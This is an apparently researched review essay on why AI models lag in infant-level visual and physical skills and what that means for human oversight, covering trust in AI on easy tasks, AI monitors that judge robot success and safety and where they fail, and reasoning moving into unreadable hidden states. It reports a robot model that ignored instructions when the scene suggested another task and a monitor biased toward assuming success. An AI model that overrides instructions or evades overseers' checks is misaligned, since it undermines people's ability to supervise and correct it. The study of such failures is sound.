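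Misunderstanding a scene can also keep a model from using abilities it shows in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always acted well. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and did much worse, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to cause failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparison is still the most direct evidence of a bottleneck, because the situations were the same in both tests and the models could make little use of their good judgement when they misunderstood the scene.

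### Science at the bench

Laboratory work requires reasoning, which models do well, but also looking at and handling objects, which they do less reliably. On VIALS-AA, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly in all three attempts. A scientist could not leave a model with that score to read images unsupervised. There is no human baseline, so the result does not show whether models lag behind scientists.

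One question shows how tools can make up for weak visual perception and where they cannot. Models had to give the size of a protein from its spot on a gel, a slab that separates proteins by weight. Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the right range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer by measuring pixels and calculating the weight from the scale. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it. More measuring could not correct this, because the error was in picking out what to measure, a skill that people develop early in life.

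Gopnik's concern about exploration also matters more here than in mathematics. R&D World describes a test in which AI agents each had six days and $3,000 to do their own research. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers were rejected. Astra's efficient exploration on ARC-AGI-3 is not strong evidence against this concern, because those games are small and the same move always has the same effect. A laboratory has far more possible experiments, and the results are noisy. Still, scientists need years to learn to choose good hypotheses, so agents can be bad at it without lacking anything that a four-year-old has.

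### Would training the early skills help?

Researchers could directly test whether early skills are a foundation for other abilities by training one copy of a model to track hidden objects and another on the same amount of unrelated video, then comparing them on tasks neither had practised, such as repairing a machine or reading a laboratory gel. If Li and colleagues are right, the copy that learned to track objects should do better. If it improved only on puzzles similar to its training, tracking would be a useful skill but not a foundation.

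The closest experiments trained other skills, such as handling objects, rather than core knowledge itself. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents nanoAstra, a multimodal model that learned from over 5,000 hours of robot experience together with general pictures and text. It could then handle objects in tasks it had not trained on, and it kept most of its other abilities, though they declined somewhat. The decline is evidence against the idea that learning to handle objects strengthens other abilities, but it is weak evidence, because new training often displaces some of what a network already knows and because the aim was to preserve the model's other abilities, not to improve them.

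*Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where a virtual robot learned language twice as fast after researchers gave it a drive to explore. The researchers added curiosity, not knowledge of objects, so the result supports Gopnik's view more than that of Li and colleagues. It may also matter little for the largest models, which learn language from text without exploring anything.

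## Do these lags matter for human oversight of AI?

AI's weakness in skills that infants show early could undermine human oversight in four ways. People may trust a capable system with easy tasks that it gets wrong, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems may misjudge what they see. Developers may mistake a weakness for a safety margin, and fixing visual weaknesses may leave people less written reasoning to check. Experiments support the first two concerns, but the other two rest mostly on argument.

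### Trusting a capable system with easy tasks

Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so people may assume the same of an AI model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make such inferences. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, from law to arithmetic. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that were likely to change one. They collected 18,972 responses, trained a small language model to predict people's estimates, and compared these predictions with the answers of eight models.

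The result depends on how heavily mistakes count. If a user relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 matches expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the user has to be 99 per cent sure, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, and GPT-4 comes last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the differences here are tiny, and the much weaker Alpaca comes first with only 0.392. The scores are also based on predicted estimates, not decisions about real work.

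Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested more directly whether people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans. ChatGPT solved 82 per cent of 414 school mathematics problems, while people solved 67 per cent, and it was no more likely to solve the problems that people found easy. Participants still expected it to do better on the easy problems, though the effect was only about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results. They also raised their estimates more after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one.

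In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or an AI and saw each result. The AI solved 66 per cent of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a black box. The two groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the difference suggests that a human-like design encourages this mistake. Similarly, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's own.

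Errors on easy tasks do not always put people off more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents. More errors lowered the bids, but the difficulty of the diagrams with errors made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of skill if it is clear, as it was here.

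Real patterns of failure are less clear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in 136 groups of four similar ones. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra answered all four questions correctly four times each in 92 per cent of groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 74 per cent. In most groups where a stronger model failed, it had trouble with only one of the four questions. A user who tries one version of an easy task can therefore overestimate a model's reliability.

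About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting objects. Question types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (ρ = −0.64), although the researchers had selected questions because at least one model got them wrong. This mismatch may not shrink as models improve. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were no better at predicting what students find difficult, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for a model widens when the model reasons more.

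Anthropic's models hedged, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives, on 39 per cent of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear how useful this hedging is as a warning to users.

These experiments show that people form mistaken expectations, but not that they check an AI's work less carefully when it looks easy. They plausibly do, because a supervisor with limited time will probably check the work that looks hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that a model with high average accuracy can still be hard to use if users cannot tell where its gaps are.

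### Machines that watch machines

People cannot watch every robot, so developers increasingly use multimodal models to judge whether a robot has completed its task. In *FailBench* (2026), Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan tested 13 such judges on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful attempts and on failed ones, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77 per cent. No judge scored above 60 per cent on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact.

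The judges did well when they could tell the result from which object had moved, but poorly when they had to see whether a part was fully in place. The researchers read the reasoning of one of the strongest models and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear, which is the wrong way for a monitor to err. More reasoning did not help, and a majority vote of the three best judges was hardly better than the best one alone. Cropping the picture to the relevant part raised Gemini's score by about 2 points.

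Safety monitoring is harder, because the monitor has to recognise danger before the robot moves. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models 300 questions, each with camera views, the robot's position and its planned movement for about the next second. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest balanced accuracy, at 73.0 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 72.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3. In scenes with a knife and a person's hand, the models reacted to the knife but not to the hand's position.

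Models make the same kind of mistake when checking building sites for hazards. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports that a Qwen model caught 93 per cent of one type of hazard but recognised only 11 per cent of the safe scenes, because it flagged almost any worker near machinery. Its balanced accuracy was 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Like the models that counted four legs on a five-legged dog, it relied on what usually goes together instead of what was in the picture. Workers might well switch off a monitor that raised so many false alarms.

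A robot can make a similar mistake when a person tries to correct it. One robot model that Xie and Alanwar tested did the instructed task in 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction indicated which task to do. When the layout of the scene suggested a different task from the instruction, the model never followed the instruction.

Weak spatial skill only partly explains the low scores. Many of Shan and colleagues' questions gave the planned movement as a list of joint positions, which people would probably find hard to picture too. With richer inputs and an example of each type of hazard, the best model scored 81.0 per cent.

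Models also have trouble judging whether a video obeys physics. In *PhysVista* (2026), Peng, Lu and colleagues asked models to compare the physical plausibility of two videos. GPT-6 Sol was right 54 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 57 per cent of the time. Some pairs were equally plausible, so guessing would probably score below 50 per cent. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) compared models' judgements with people's on 160 pairs of videos. A model that simply gave its verdict agreed with people about 13 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other.

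Small specialised monitors can do much better in familiar conditions. Shan and colleagues trained one that first predicts how the scene will look after the movement. It scored 94.2 per cent on the 300 questions and cut the share of simulated trials with a hazard from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent. On a real robot, it reduced staged hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. But its balanced accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent on tasks it had not been trained on.

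*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar drop for a model that judges whether robots completed their tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2 per cent on the type of robot it was mostly built for, but in unfamiliar laboratories and on unfamiliar robots it separated successes from failures no better than the model Chen started from. Specialised monitors may therefore be least reliable in new situations, where people need them most.

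General-purpose models can still be useful as one safeguard among several. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found in three case studies that these models could warn of unsafe events before they happened. But a monitor has to be fast, and *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that the smaller, faster models that can run on a robot generally scored lower on physical safety.

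Some monitors will also have to work out who knows what, such as whether a worker has noticed the robot behind them. The best models did this almost perfectly in Ackerman's text game when they could reason in writing, but tracking what people know in live video could be much harder.

### Is a lag a safety margin?

A company might supervise a robot loosely because tests show that it cannot open doors. This is safe only if the robot really lacks the skill and the company notices when that changes.

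How much a failed test reveals depends on how often a capable model would fail it too. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a skill, and that a model without it always fails the test. If a poor set-up makes even a skilled model fail 60 per cent of the time, then after a failure the chance that the model has the skill is still

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5 per cent.

If a skilled model would fail only 5 per cent of the time, the chance drops to about 5 per cent.

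A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) asked an open model whether generated robot videos were physically plausible. It scored 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When they asked about specific errors, such as objects vanishing or passing through each other, it scored 0.75. GPT-6 Astra also did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that let it keep its memory.

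Even a real weakness may not last until the next model. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in mid-2026 to expose mistakes by the leading models of the time, and by November the best models answered nearly all of them correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 50 per cent of the question groups without a mistake, and version 5.2 answered 74 per cent.

Other weaknesses have changed little. The table shows the percentage accuracy that Peng and colleagues measured for older and newer models from the same two companies.

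| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting video frames in order | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
| Recognising camera movement | 38.5 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 69.5 |
| Predicting what happens next | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| Estimating relative size | 43.3 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Recognising what the video cannot show | 76.1 | 60.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 |

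The size test seems to have had only about 60 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance. But the newer models are clearly much better at following a video and not much better at predicting how it continues.

Some gaps have persisted for decades, such as the one Moravec noticed in 1988 between reasoning and everyday physical skill, so it is reasonable to expect robots to remain clumsy at some household tasks for a while. That expectation is a weaker reason to relax safeguards, because a model may find a way around its weakness, for example by directing a separate controller that has the missing skill. Supervising an incapable robot too closely wastes money, but a capable robot left unsupervised could injure someone.

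A developer who relies on a model's weakness should therefore retest for it with every new model, using the best set-up available. This recommendation is inferred from test scores, not from evidence that companies have relaxed their safeguards after a model failed a test.

### Repairs that leave less to read

Overseers can check a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning helps the model much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on groups of mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its score on groups of visual questions fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent. If models lose visual detail when they put it into words, developers have an incentive to let them reason in images or in hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network.

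Xie and Alanwar support this idea with estimates that people's senses take in about a billion bits per second, while speech conveys about 39. The comparison is less persuasive for machines, which can write far faster than anyone can talk. A model could describe a picture in much more detail than a person would, although a long description would take longer to check.

Reasoning in images can be readable. An overseer could look at a map a model has drawn and see that the door is in the wrong place. Shan and colleagues' monitor predicts small pictures of what will happen. On the real robot, there were 6 hazards in 60 runs with these pictures and 13 without them. A person could inspect the pictures too, but could not tell from them how the monitor turned them into a risk score.

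A model's hidden states are harder to check than code it writes. Probes can recover particular facts from hidden states, but researchers have to know what to look for. Models that could run Python did very well on BabyVision's picture puzzles, so tools may help models overcome some visual weaknesses while leaving a record that people can follow.

Recent studies, including Wang et al. (November 2026), find that models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative. Moving visual reasoning into hidden states would probably add to this trend, but the size of the trade-off between accuracy and oversight is unknown. Researchers could measure it by training two versions of a model, one that reasons about pictures in words and one that uses hidden states, and comparing their accuracy and how often people catch their mistakes.
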